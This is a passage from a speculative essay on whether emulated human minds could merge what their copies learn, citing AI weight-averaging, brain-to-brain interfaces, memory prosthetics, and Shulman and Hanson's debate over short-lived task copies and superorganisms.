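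CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes an interview in which Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange around a trillion bits each time they merge their learning. At Landauer's rate of two bits a second, a person would need about 16,000 years to take in that much. But the comparison exaggerates the copies' advantage, because most of those bits don't represent anything new that a copy has learned.

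Engineers train most networks by gradient descent. They calculate which small change to each weight would most reduce the error, make that change, and repeat. Hinton's method works because, if two identical copies each take one step using different data, the average of their steps is exactly the step a single network would have taken using both sets of data. From the second step on, the copies have different weights, so the match is only approximate, and it gets worse the longer they train apart. DiLoCo shows that averaging can remain a very good approximation for hundreds of steps. The specialists that Lee and colleagues merged had trained apart for far more steps than that.

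An emulation has features from both sides of Hinton's divide. It is digital, so the technician can make exact copies and read every connection, and differences in hardware no longer matter. But it has to learn as a brain does, and nobody has shown that a brain's changes are steps towards reducing any single measure of error. The averaging rule might therefore not hold for emulations even for the first step. Hinton's agents also differ from one another only briefly, whereas the chemist and the statistician have been apart for a year.

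### AI firms that pool what their copies learn

Some recent writers on AI assume that the merging problem will be solved. In his January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a "mega-Sundar", an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that constantly makes specialised copies of itself and reabsorbs what they have learned. Patel says that the essay isn't about emulations of existing humans, and that he is only 25% sure it roughly describes how fully automated firms will work.

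He suggests that mega-Sundar could learn from its copies through written summaries, direct exchange of internal representations, or surgery on its weights to insert particular insights. Writing summaries is a form of teaching, which emulations could do too. Surgery would require engineers to know where an insight is stored, so it would not work on black boxes.

In June 2025, Patel argued on Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that AIs able to learn on the job could combine what all their copies had learned, so that one AI would in effect learn every job in the economy. He gave about even odds that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a human does by 2032. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a more specific proposal from the researcher Beren Millidge. Agents would do jobs, then bring their learning back to a "hive mind" model by distillation, which means training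 one network to imitate others.

Distillation avoids the problems of averaging because it works however each copy stores its knowledge. But it isn't merging in the sense that matters for emulations, because the hive mind has to study. An AI company can do that studying in another training run, but an emulated researcher would have to live through it, no faster than a brain can learn.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel also suggests that the first thousand copies to work as consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next thousand would learn less. If copies in the same job mostly learn the same things, a clan loses less by failing to merge them than by failing to merge the chemist and the statistician, who have learned different things.

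### What carries over to emulations

Emulations would share the two features that make merging networks possible at all, an exact common start and complete access to every connection. Several other things that engineers rely on would be missing or much harder to get:

- **A known objective.** Engineers can measure a network's error and train it further to repair a bad merge. Nobody knows of a single number that a brain is trying to reduce.
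- **Cheap tests.** A language model can sit thousands of exam questions in an afternoon. A merged researcher might seem fine for a month before her memories began to confuse her. At a thousand times human speed that month would take only about 44 minutes, but she would still have to live through it.
- **Fixed wiring.** Two copies of a language model always have the same connections. Two brains gain and lose different synapses.
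- **A clean stopping point.** Engineers can stop training a network, average its weights and restart it with nothing else to restore. A brain is always active, and averaging the firing of two brains that are thinking about different things would probably produce nonsense. The merged brain might have to start from one copy's activity, or from deep sleep.
- **Freedom to throw away failures.** Engineers delete bad merges all the time. A badly merged researcher might be a confused and frightened person who doesn't want to be deleted. The originals would be safe, since the clan could keep snapshots of both, but that doesn't help her.

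### An hour apart and a year apart

Nobody has tested a method for merging brains, but there are good reasons to think one could be found for copies that diverged only an hour ago. Artificial networks lose very little when they are merged frequently. Smaller changes also tend to interfere less with each other. In a system that responds smoothly, halving both copies' changes cuts the interference between them to about a quarter.

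Random fluctuation shouldn't be a serious obstacle over an hour either. The spine that typically changes by 30% in a day would change by about 6% in an hour if its fluctuations were independent from one moment to the next. Adding two copies' fluctuations would change it by about 9%, which is how much it would change over two ordinary hours in one brain, and people tolerate that all the time.

Even then, merging may lose things that a copy has experienced only once. It would also have to be extremely reliable before a clan could use it routinely. Copies who merged every waking hour would do so 5,840 times a year. If each merge had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing lasting harm that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such harm in a year would be about 44%.

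The claim that there is no known method for merging copies is much stronger when the copies are a year apart. When networks have drifted far apart, averaging and adding can leave them worse than their common ancestor, and the best repairs discard most of what the copies learned. Copies that had spent the year on similar work might merge better, as large pretrained networks do, and nobody knows how far a year of human learning would move a brain on a scale like Lee and colleagues'. But if one copy spent the year specializing in chemistry and the other in statistics, no result from artificial networks shows how to combine what they learned in one brain without further training.

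## Linking brains and moving memories between them

If nobody can combine two copies' connections after a year apart, their clan might pass signals between the brains instead. It could wire the copies together, stimulate one brain with patterns recorded from the other, or play one copy's recorded experience to the other. The receiving brain would do any learning by its usual rules, so nobody would have to calculate how its synapses should change.

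### Wiring two brains together

Sotala and Valpola use the term "coalescence" for their version of this. Artificial connections would join two brains, much as nerve fibres join the two hemispheres of one brain, until anything one mind could consciously recall was available to the other. The statistician could then use the chemist's knowledge, which would remain stored in the chemist's brain.

The main evidence comes from the reverse operation, cutting the corpus callosum, which surgeons sometimes do to treat severe epilepsy. This bundle of 200–250 million fibres connects the hemispheres, and after it is cut the two halves seem to know different things. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) describes a typical test. When a word is shown only to the right hemisphere, the patient says he saw nothing, because the left hemisphere usually controls speech, but his left hand picks out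 the object the word names. When researchers asked each hemisphere of one boy what he wanted to be, the left answered draughtsman and the right answered racing driver. Sotala and Valpola reason that if cutting connections splits one mind into two, adding connections should join two minds into one.

But two separate brains, unlike the hemispheres of one brain, have not had a lifetime to learn what each other's signals mean. Sotala and Valpola accept that this learning takes time, and they expect a brain to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with an artificial extension.

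The nearest natural case is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, conjoined twins whose brains connect at the thalamus. According to Zohny and Savulescu, each twin can report what the other's eyes see, Krista dislikes some foods that only Tatiana is eating, and both react when either is hurt. The twins also say they can talk to each other silently, though Zohny and Savulescu know of no test of this. Apparently, two people can share a great deal of sensation through connected brains and still remain two people. None of this shows that one twin can use what only the other has studied.

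Sotala and Valpola think that joining two minds would probably take at least millions of connections. One of the implants they describe, which let a patient control a robotic hand, had only 96 electrodes. Emulations would not have this shortage, because a connection between two brains could be the same kind of software as a connection within one. The engineers would still have to decide which neurons to connect. With copies, they could start from the researcher's own wiring. Wherever a fibre ran from her left hemisphere to a neuron in her right, they could add a branch to the matching neuron in the other copy. Nobody knows whether a brain could cope with so many extra signals.

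Sotala (2009), in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?*, gives another reason to start with copies. Joining two minds safely may require a method tailored to those two minds, but a method that worked for two copies could quickly spread to the rest of their clan.

### The exocortex

Sotala and Valpola prefer to link minds through an exocortex, an artificial extension of the cortex that would work with the brain as closely as the brain's own parts work with each other. Each person would grow used to an exocortex, and engineers would then connect the exocortices. The proposal makes three assumptions about the cortex:

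- **It uses roughly the same method everywhere.** Engineers would then not need to copy hundreds of different circuits. When surgeons redirected fibres carrying visual signals to the auditory cortex of young animals, that area developed visual representations.
- **Scientists understand fairly well how it directs attention.** In the theory that Sotala and Valpola use, called biased competition, an area may have several possible interpretations of its input, and signals from other areas help one of them win. An exocortex that followed the same rule could take part in the competition.
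- **It can move information between areas.** Memories that form in the hippocampus gradually become established in the cortex. Some mammals also sleep with one hemisphere at a time, and the sleeping half reportedly remembers what it missed only after both halves have been awake together.

The last assumption matters most for merging. If half a brain can catch up on what it slept through, two linked copies might gradually learn what happened in each other's year. But the sleeping half only has to catch up on a few hours, over connections it has used all its life. The first assumption is also less helpful for adults than it sounds, because mature areas of cortex have already specialised and lost much of their flexibility.

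A direct link would also have a serious practical drawback. Sotala and Valpola think a biological brain can support only one focus of conscious attention, so a chemist and a statistician whose brains were directly linked would probably think about one thing at a time. The clan would pay to run two brains but get only one stream of work. An exocortex might support several streams that shared one set of synapses, but it would then need to be more than a copy of ordinary cortex.

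Separating the pair would undo most of the benefit. Each would lose access to whatever was stored only in the other's brain, and would keep only what she had learned while they were joined. A clan could leave its members linked permanently, but directly linking every pair in a clan of a thousand, with 200 million fibres per link, would take about 100 trillion fibres, roughly as many as there are synapses in one brain. Routing signals through a shared hub would take far fewer, but every member would have to learn to use the hub.

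Sotala and Valpola say they aim only to establish that coalescence is possible in principle, and that they deliberately pass over most of the details. The questions they leave open include how long integration would take, how to make it safe, and whether two minds that had joined could later separate without serious damage.

### Signals between living people

Experimenters have linked human brains without surgery, though the links carry very little information. In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014) had six people play a computer game in pairs. When the sender imagined a movement, a computer detected this from electrodes on the scalp, and a magnetic pulse to the receiver's motor cortex produced the movement. The sender transmitted a command to move, but no skill at the game.

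Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues (2014), in *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, connected people's brains over the internet. According to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, the sender imagined moving the hands for a 1 and the feet for a 0, and the receiver saw a flash of light for a 1 and none for a 0. Stocco, Prat and colleagues (2015), in *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind*, used a similar link to let one person guess what another was thinking of. In *BrainNet*, two people who could see a game like Tetris each told a third, who could not, whether to rotate the falling block.

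In these last experiments, each signal carried one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Twenty answers can single out one of about a million things, which is enough for a guessing game. At Landauer's rate, what the chemist learned in a year comes to about 42 million bits, and a receiver who saw 42 million flashes would still have to decode them and study the result.

Reading information out of brains has advanced further than writing it in. Zohny and Savulescu cite two implants that turned people's neural signals into sentences, at 62 and 78 words a minute. But the chemist and the statistician could already exchange sentences by talking.

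Copies might do better. Hanson suggests that ems could read each other's surface thoughts by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. If the chemist is picturing a molecule, engineers could copy the activity of her visual areas into the same areas of the statistician's brain, and the statistician might then picture it too. This would be easiest just after the branch point, when the same neurons still do the same jobs in both. Later, engineers would have to correct for representational drift. They could do this by showing both copies the same few thousand pictures and matching the patterns of activity they produce in each brain.

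Even a perfect match would convey only what the chemist was thinking at that moment. The statistician might see the molecule clearly but not know why it would explode, because that knowledge is in connections the chemist isn't using to picture it. Surface reading could still help the clan members trust each other, since a copy might find it harder to hide a plan while she was thinking about it.

### Writing a memory into another brain

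Sotala and Valpola also consider copying part of a mind without joining the minds. If engineers could copy the contents of an exocortex, or part of an emulated brain, people might donate their memories to a public store and others might absorb whatever was useful. In the extreme case, minds would share nearly all their knowledge and differ only in their basic goals. Sotala and Valpola are unsure whether memories could be moved without the values that came with them.

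In the experiment closest to such a transfer, *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013) used six "donor" rats and five "recipients" in a memory task with two levers. A rat pressed whichever lever was presented, waited, and then had to choose the other lever when both appeared. The donors had practised with long waits. The recipients knew the rule but had never had to remember the lever for more than about three seconds.

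A donor and a recipient worked at the same time in separate chambers, each offered the same lever. When the donor pressed it, a mathematical model checked whether the donor's hippocampal activity was the kind that usually came before a correct choice. If it was, the equipment stimulated the recipient's hippocampus with the corresponding pattern for up to three seconds, through electrodes in matching positions. The recipient then waited 8, 12 or 16 seconds. Recipients chose correctly significantly more often with the stimulation than without it, but still did worse than fully trained rats. Scrambled patterns and patterns delivered three seconds late did not help.

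Deadwyler and colleagues contrast this with an earlier link between two rats' brains, in which stimulation came at the moment of the response. Theirs came up to 16 seconds before the choice, so it can't simply have triggered a movement. They conclude that they transferred a memory code.

That description is generous, because the recipient had just pressed the same lever itself, so the donor's pattern gave it no new information. The stimulation probably strengthened a memory that the recipient was already forming. It didn't teach the rule of the task, which the recipient had learned in the ordinary way, or anything else from the donor's training. The pattern carried only one bit, left or right. At three seconds a bit, the chemist's 42 million bits would take about four years of continuous stimulation, although engineers could write much richer patterns into an emulation than into a rat.

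More encouragingly, patterns from two different donors looked much alike and helped the same recipient about equally. Two copies of one person would have far more in common than these rats did. But each electrode can affect many neurons at once, so the match between donors may only mean that the rats' hippocampi were similar on a coarse scale.

### Memory implants in people

The human studies have moved patterns only within a single brain. In the first trial, eight patients with epilepsy or brain injuries received stimulation based on their own hippocampal activity. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* reports that performance on a memory task improved by about 35%, but that nobody has yet established how widely the effect applies.

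Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tried to write something more specific. They recorded from 14 epilepsy patients while the patients looked at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles, and calculated a fixed pattern for each category in each patient. Later they stimulated the patient's hippocampus with a pattern as a new picture appeared, and tested recognition up to about 75 minutes afterwards.

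When the pattern matched the picture's category, memory improved significantly in 9 of the 67 combinations of patient and category, and got worse in 5. When the pattern was for the wrong category, memory improved in 7 and got worse in 9. Nearly all the gains from matching patterns were in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Each combination had only about six or seven trials with matching stimulation, so these counts are very uncertain. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns were less specific than they had intended. The patients also saw every picture themselves, so no one got the memory of a particular picture from the pattern for its category.

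The review *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface* describes how researchers created a new memory in rodents. They tagged the hippocampal neurons that were active while an animal was in a particular place, then reactivated them during an unpleasant experience, and the animal formed a fear memory. But the tagged neurons were the animal's own and already represented a place it had visited. According to the review, it remains unclear whether inducing sequences of activity could recreate a memory as rich as a natural one.

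Transfers between animals can also have a real effect while carrying little information. In *RNA from Trained Aplysia Can Induce an Epigenetic Engram for Long-Term Sensitization*, researchers gave sea slugs a series of tail shocks, then injected RNA from their nervous systems into untrained slugs, whose withdrawal reflex then lasted longer. The untrained slugs had become more sensitive but had not received a memory of any particular event.

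Emulations would not be limited by the number of electrodes, but the meaning of the patterns would still be a problem. If a pattern in the hippocampus works partly as an index to knowledge in the cortex, as many neuroscientists think, it will be of little use to a brain that lacks that knowledge. Writing the chemist's pattern for "the day the catalyst failed" into the statistician's hippocampus would be like giving her a library's catalogue card without the book. Transplants should therefore work best for small additions to what both copies already know. A whole new subject would have to be added piece by piece, with each piece building on the last, much as a student would learn it.

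### Replaying a recorded year

Engineers could avoid having to find the right pattern by playing the statistician a recording of everything the chemist saw, heard and felt. She would still need a full subjective year to experience the chemist's year, and faster hardware would not shorten that subjective time. In a clan of a thousand, one copy would need 999 subjective years to experience a year from each of the others, which is far longer than Hanson expects an em to stay competitive.

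The recording also can't respond to her. Suppose the chemist reached for a flask with her right hand. If the statistician tries to pick up a different one with her left, she will still see and feel the right hand closing on the first flask. She has had a different year, so she will notice different things and make different choices than the chemist did, perhaps within seconds. From then on she can only experience what the chemist did. She may learn what a dangerous reaction looks like, but she will get little practice at deciding what to do about it.

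A fresh copy from Monday's snapshot could avoid this. With the same inputs and random numbers as the chemist, she would make the same choices, so the recording would always fit. But replay is perfectly accurate only when the receiver has no separate experiences of her own to combine with it. After a year she would be identical to the chemist, and the technician could have produced the same result in a moment by copying the chemist.

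Engineers might instead make the statistician's whole brain repeat the chemist's activity, including the thoughts and decisions. They would have to override her neurons continually, because her own connections would keep producing different activity. If her synapses changed only according to which neurons fired and when, she would end up with the chemist's changes on top of her own. This would be a very slow way to add the two copies' changes together, and it would cause the same interference as adding them directly.

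Brains do replay their own experiences. *The 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* describes Matt Wilson and Bruce McNaughton's finding that place cells in sleeping rats repeat sequences from the day's exploration. These replays coincide with short bursts of activity called ripples, and disrupting the ripples just after learning makes rats do worse on later tests of spatial memory. So consolidating a memory doesn't seem to require reliving the whole experience. If engineers could trigger the chemist's replays in the statistician while she slept, the transfer might take much less than a year. But a rat's replay repeats patterns its brain has already produced, whereas the statistician's brain would be receiving the chemist's patterns for the first time.

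A more practical use of recordings would be to play short excerpts, such as the ten minutes in which the chemist first recognised a runaway reaction. Such excerpts could supplement ordinary teaching well, especially for skills that are hard to put into words.

### Whether the copies would agree

If a method could merge the chemist and the statistician into one researcher, each would first have to decide whether to go through with it. In his 1971 paper *Personal Identity*, Parfit imagined fusing with a person whose tastes and intentions differed from his own. Compatible traits could survive together, so if someone who liked Palladio fused with someone who liked Giotto, the resulting person would like both. Opposed traits would weaken or cancel out, so a Labour voter and a Conservative voter would become a floating voter. Parfit thought it less absurd to regard fusion as death than division,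 because the person who results from a fusion is not wholly like either original. But he also held that what matters in survival can come in degrees.

By that standard, copies have much less to fear from fusion than strangers do. The merged researcher would have the same first thirty or forty years as both copies and, if the merge worked, would remember both versions of the last year. If the technician would otherwise end the chemist and keep the statistician, a chemist who agrees with Parfit should much prefer to merge. But a chemist who thinks she is one unbroken stream of experience may see little difference between merging and being ended.

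Zohny and Savulescu use Parfit's ideas of connectedness and continuity to argue that the speed of a merger matters. They call two people who have fully merged a "singular duo". If the merger is rapid and radical, the duo may be continuous with both people but no longer closely connected to either, which they describe as a kind of death. A gradual merger could preserve both identities. For copies, how much they have diverged probably matters more than how fast they merge. Even an instant merger would change very little for copies who branched an hour ago, while the chemist and the statistician might have to give up convictions they formed during their year apart.

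One mind might also dominate the other. Zohny and Savulescu worry about people being "locked out" of a merger while their partner decides what the pair says and does. If the two were copies, outsiders might struggle to notice, because the dominant one would look and sound just like the other.

The researcher could agree to the merger before Monday's snapshot, on condition that it ends if it changes her deepest values. But the merged person might not want to end it. Zohny and Savulescu compare this to a patient whose brain implant relieves her tremors but changes her personality. She had asked in advance for her personality to be preserved, but she now likes her new self and refuses the adjustment that might restore the old one. They doubt that advance instructions can resolve such cases.

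Emulations could at least experiment first. The clan could keep snapshots of the chemist and the statistician, merge two fresh copies, and ask the merged person whether she was glad. A no would be useful, but a yes might only mean that merging had changed her into someone who approved of merging. Sotala and Valpola point out that a person who wants to preserve her identity might accept such a merger, since another copy of her would survive. But the copies who had to merge might refuse because they, too, would want to preserve their identities.

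The decision also affects other people. The chemist may know secrets that a friend told only to her, and the merged researcher would know them while also having the statistician's loyalties. If each copy had married during the year, the merged researcher would have two spouses. Sotala and Valpola ask whether a merged mind is bound by contracts that either original signed, and what happens to its own contracts if it splits again. In *Merging Minds*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues argue that current theories of collective agency and responsibility don't adequately describe people whose minds are linked.

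Reluctance to merge might not last. Sotala and Valpola expect that if merging makes minds more productive, those willing to merge will earn more and can afford more copies of themselves. Even if most people refuse at first, much of the population could soon descend from the few who agree.

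## Short-lived task copies

If copies can't be merged, a clan has to choose whether to keep paying for the hardware of each copy that finishes a job, store her as a snapshot, or end her. Shulman and Hanson both think short-lived copies would be very useful, but they picture them differently and disagree about what kind of society would result.

### A fresh worker for every task

Shulman first notes that people work better at some times than others. They get tired, bored and distracted, and they lose hours to sleep. If a clan saved the researcher's state regularly, it could find out when she was at her best. Suppose that was 10:10 one Tuesday morning, after a good night's sleep. Whenever a short task comes up, the technician starts a copy from that snapshot, gives her the task, and deletes her when she finishes. The next copy starts from the same snapshot, equally rested, and remembers nothing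 since then, so someone has to tell her the date.

Some jobs need knowledge that the researcher doesn't have. For these, a copy studies first, the technician takes a new snapshot, and task copies made from that snapshot do the work in short pieces. Shulman says this might raise productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. His estimate is a guess, since the studies he cites are about medical errors during long hospital shifts and rest breaks from computer work, and no experiment could keep a human worker at her best moment all year.

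Hanson's version is closer to an ordinary working day: an em makes a task copy, or spur, in the morning, and the spur retires or ends by the evening, though many tasks take only an hour. He estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. Most of this saving could come from not needing rest. Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours a day, so a long-lived em needs 24 hours of hardware for 12 hours of work, while a spur who starts rested can work for nearly all the time she runs. If engineers found a way for ems to work without sleep, spurs would lose much of their advantage.

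The price of these savings is that the clan gives up whatever the spur would have learned from the task.

### Who learns from whom

In both accounts, knowledge passes only from a copy to the copies that someone later makes from her. For our researcher, the result is a tree:

```
Monday's snapshot
├─ task copy 1: an hour of proofreading, then ended
├─ task copy 2: an hour of budgeting, then ended
├─ the chemist: a year of chemistry
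│   └─ the chemist's snapshot
│       ├─ task copy 3: plans a synthesis, then ended
│       ├─ task copy 4: checks a safety report, then ended
│       └─ the chemist: another year of chemistry
└─ the statistician: a year of statistics
    └─ the statistician's snapshot
        └─ task copy 5: designs a trial, then ended
```

A copy knows only what happened along her own line, traced up to the top. Task copy 3 knows a year of chemistry and everything from before Monday. If task copy 4 discovers that a solvent has the wrong label, copy 3 will learn this only if somebody tells her, even though the two started from the same snapshot a minute apart. Branches never rejoin, and no copies are made from the task copies, so no later copy inherits what they learn. Most of the cells in your body are in a similar position, since your children can't inherit a useful mutation in a skin cell.

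Since later copies inherit only from the few who study, the clan should choose those few carefully. Hanson says ems want little variation in productivity among workers but a lot among trainees. A clan can copy its best trainee a million times, while a bad trainee wastes only one copy's time. Shulman imagines putting thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of teaching, building the next generation from those who do best, and deleting the rest.

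Selecting the best trainee is a poor substitute for merging. If the trainees' results follow a bell curve, the best of a thousand will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Using a thousand times as many trainees therefore increases the best one's lead over the average by only about half. The selected trainee also has none of what the others learned.

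### When it pays to keep a worker

A simple model gives an idea of how much learning the clan can afford to lose. Suppose a long-lived worker costs 2 for each hour of work, including her rest, and a task copy costs 1. Task copies produce 1 unit of work an hour, because each starts from the same snapshot. The long-lived worker also begins at 1 but improves steadily, reaching *P* by the end of the period. Her average productivity is (1 + *P*)/2, so for each unit of cost she produces

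(1 + *P*) / 4

The task copies produce 1 for each unit of cost, so the long-lived worker does better only if *P* is greater than 3, meaning that her productivity has to more than triple. Once it has doubled, an hour of her work is as good value as an hour of a fresh copy's, but she still has to make up for the earlier hours, when it was worse value. If she costs three times as much as a task copy, the top of Hanson's range, her productivity has to more than quintuple.

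The clan can also combine the two by training one worker on the job, taking a snapshot, and using task copies from then on. Suppose productivity rises from 1 to 3 over 2,000 hours of practice and then levels off. The table shows what different amounts of this work would cost.

| Method | 1,000 units | 4,000 units | 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained task copies | 1,000 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
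| One long-lived worker | 1,460 | 4,000 | 68,000 |
| Train one worker, then use task copies | 1,000 (no training) | 3,200 (750 hours' training) | 36,000 (2,000 hours' training) |

Training isn't worth it for a small job. For a large job of 100,000 units, the trained worker's first 2,000 hours cost 4,000 and produce 4,000 units. Her task copies then produce the other 96,000 units at three an hour, for 32,000. Hanson likewise says that training becomes cheaper if you train one copy and then make many.

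If the clan were in a hurry and gave the whole job to 25 untrained long-lived workers, the job would cost 100,000, the same as with untrained task copies, because each of the 25 would have to learn it separately. Long-lived workers who started from the trained snapshot would avoid this, but to beat task copies from the same snapshot, they would have to triple their productivity again, from 3 to 9.

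The model assumes that the work stays the same. In a comment on Caplan's review at Econlib, a reader asked why anyone would leave an em running after it had done its task. Hanson replied that in many jobs workers keep learning useful things about customers, tools and suppliers. A copy made from a March snapshot won't know that a supplier went bankrupt in April. For jobs like these, the clan would probably keep at least one worker learning, take new snapshots of her, and have task copies do the rest of the work.

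### Shulman and Hanson on superorganisms

Task copies are most useful if they don't mind being deleted. Shulman points out that a worker who cares mainly about herself would rather escape than make room for a fresh copy, while a member of a superorganism would accept deletion willingly. He expects competition to drive wages down to roughly the cost of hardware. A clan with even a modest advantage could then outbid everyone else for that hardware, and workers who refused deletion could no longer afford to run. A country could ban deleting copies, but if economies doubled every few weeks, it might soon fall far behind a country that allowed it.

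Short lives would also keep the clan united. A copy who lives for an hour has little time to develop new loyalties, and her replacement starts with the original ones. Shulman imagines a government that staffs its army and police with copies of one trusted snapshot, perhaps with one copy to watch each resident. It could use them to uphold a liberal constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Rival superorganisms could enforce treaties through joint teams of inspectors, regularly resetting them so that nobody could exploit what they had seen. He thinks enough agreements like this could bring the whole world under one authority.

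Shulman is probably right that the task copies would stay loyal, since adults' characters change little in a year and should hardly change in an hour. But the copies are only as loyal as their snapshot, and a clan that wants the chemist's latest skills has to copy her latest loyalties too. Short lives therefore confine most of the drift to the few copies who study. This is still a large gain, because a clan can watch ten learners much more closely than ten million workers.

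*Shulman On Superorgs* objects that if one central em sends out only brief copies, no single mind can collect what they learn from their different tasks, because copies cannot be merged. Hanson thinks innovation would suffer greatly. Suppose a clan needs ten skills, each of which takes 2,000 hours to learn. At 12 hours a day, one central em would need more than four and a half subjective years to learn them all. Ten separate learners would be ready in less than six months, for the same total cost.

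That is a good argument against having only one central em, but a clan could train ten specialists and make brief copies of each. Hanson comes close to this in a note he added to the post. He expects an efficient scale of training, where everyone doing a certain range of tasks is a copy of the same intensely trained em. Having more learners would bring the clan more innovation, but also more people whose loyalties can drift apart. Hanson's forecast has the same weakness as Shulman's scheme, because he expects spurs to do most of the work and to learn nothing lasting from it. He also expects innovation to matter less to ems than to us, because their economy can grow quickly by adding workers and machines.

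Hanson's other main reply is that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains cheaply. Before copying, an em could agree to what resources the copy starts with, and that the copy ends when she can no longer pay to live. Hanson compares this to farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough. Ems would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, so applying the same rules within a clan would cost little extra.

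This argument is persuasive for everyday business. A technician can switch off a machine at the agreed time whether or not the copy is devoted to her clan, although a copy who has changed her mind could do some damage first. But contracts help much less where no court can enforce them, and Shulman also had such cases in mind, including software piracy, politics and war. A group trying to seize the government can't rely on that government's courts to hold its members to their promises. Hanson may be right about most of the economic gains but still leave out the ones that would make superorganisms dangerous.

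In Shulman's example of war, a surprise attack would completely destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Selfish individuals would each face a 90% chance of death. Shulman says that for a superorganism this would be no worse than ordinary deletion, because it could soon replace its losses. This is true only if its snapshots and the knowledge they contain survive, so an enemy who understood this would target the archives where they are stored.

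Hanson also doubts that shared values would work on such a scale. In nature and in human organisations, values are more alike within one brain than within a family, and within a firm than within a nation. He concludes that Shulman has shown at most that em organisations might be somewhat larger than ours. This is a fair reason to doubt that one clan would take over the world, but firms and nations have never been able to recruit identical people. The human body is a more favourable comparison for Shulman, since some 30 trillion cells work together in it and nearly all of them descend from one fertilised egg.

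Hanson adds that evolution and culture have already done much to fit human minds into loyal teams, so making ems more loyal still would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. He offers no evidence of how large this loss would be. A clan might avoid it by copying people who are both loyal and mentally agile, if it can find them.

### Would copies live longer if merging worked?

When a clan ends a task copy, it loses what she learned because her learning can't be merged into another copy. But the clan runs her for only an hour to save on rest, and that saving would remain even if merging worked. The clan would probably use task copies even more, since it could start a thousand rested researchers, let them work for an hour, and add everything they learned to one mind. Clans keep workers running mainly to preserve what they have learned, and with merging they would no longer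 need to.

Some task copies would have to end even then, because they are useful only if they don't bring back what they know. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed environment that lets out only one bit of information. Suppose the chemist wants the statistician to fund a discovery that she can't reveal. Each puts a spur into the safe. The chemist's spur explains the discovery, the statistician's spur decides whether to fund it, and only a yes or a no comes out. Merging the statistician's spur back into the statistician would give away the secret. Hanson also suggests using spurs for counselling and auditing, and having police spurs read private information but report only violations of the law.

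Disloyalty can be another reason not to merge. If a copy has taken a bribe or changed sides, merging her may bring her disloyalty back to the clan along with her skills.

Work that depends on knowing a lot about the project so far favours longer lives. Suppose each task copy has to read about the project before she can do anything useful. If she costs half as much per hour as a long-lived worker who already knows the project, she is still cheaper as long as she spends less than half her life reading. If she lives for an hour, she has to finish reading in less than 30 minutes. If she needs five hours to understand the project, she has to run for more than ten, which is most of a working day by Hanson's standards.

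Snapshots help when the work divides into independent pieces. For example, one copy reads for five hours, the technician takes a snapshot, and a hundred task copies each do a different piece. Snapshots help much less when every step depends on the last, because each new copy has to find out what the previous one did. Hanson expects that some very fast ems, alone or in small teams, might spend their whole subjective lifetimes building a single piece of software.

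### Experiments with relays

People have tried working in short shifts with nothing but written notes to connect them. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the idea with a thought experiment that could almost be about a clan. You have 15 minutes to answer a hard question, but you can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who have 15 subjective minutes each. If each of them can delegate to 100 more, you have 10,100 assistants. Ought, a research organisation, wanted to know whether such a group could solve problems that nobody in it has time to understand as a whole. (Its larger aim was to find safe ways of using machine learning for complicated reasoning.)

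In autumn 2018, Ought tested a simpler version with 103 volunteer programmers. Each worked for ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle, then left their notes and code for someone who hadn't seen the problem. One of the puzzles would have taken a single programmer 20 to 90 minutes. The volunteers spent a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four.

That is an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, and one person might have solved many of them in that time. But this was not a careful comparison. The players were new to this way of working, and 15 of the 40 puzzles had five players or fewer. Relays of practised players might do much better.

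The relays' failures are more informative than their success rate. One player recalled sometimes spending the whole ten minutes reading a ten-page document that had no clear next step. The longest relay had 41 players and made good progress, but one wrong line of code survived to the end because nobody had time to find it. Players did better when somebody had left them a small, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. They gradually learned to label their notes so that others knew what they could skip.

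In a different experiment, Ought (2020) had people judge claims about film reviews without reading the reviews. An expert read a review and wrote a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, supported by smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, and the method accepted a claim only if every step seemed sound. With the best settings, which the researchers chose after seeing the results, it accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Its accuracy was 69%, but two other reasonable settings gave 59% and 55%, not much better than guessing.

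Many of the mistakes happened because the evidence was spread throughout the review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, based on quotations in which the characters were called "kids" and "brats". Anybody who read the whole review could tell that the characters were immature adults, but no short quotation showed this. A task copy who sees only her own part of a project could easily make the same kind of mistake.

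Copies of one person should be better at relays than strangers, because they would share abbreviations and habits and could all start from a snapshot of someone who had already read the problem. Many of Hanson's spurs would also have an hour instead of ten minutes. But copies would be worse at catching each other's mistakes. If a habit makes one copy read past a faulty line of code, the next 40 will probably read past it too. Ought found that judges disagreed widely, so it had to combine several people's answers. Copies would disagree much less, so averaging their answers would remove fewer of their errors.

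### The ethics of ending a copy

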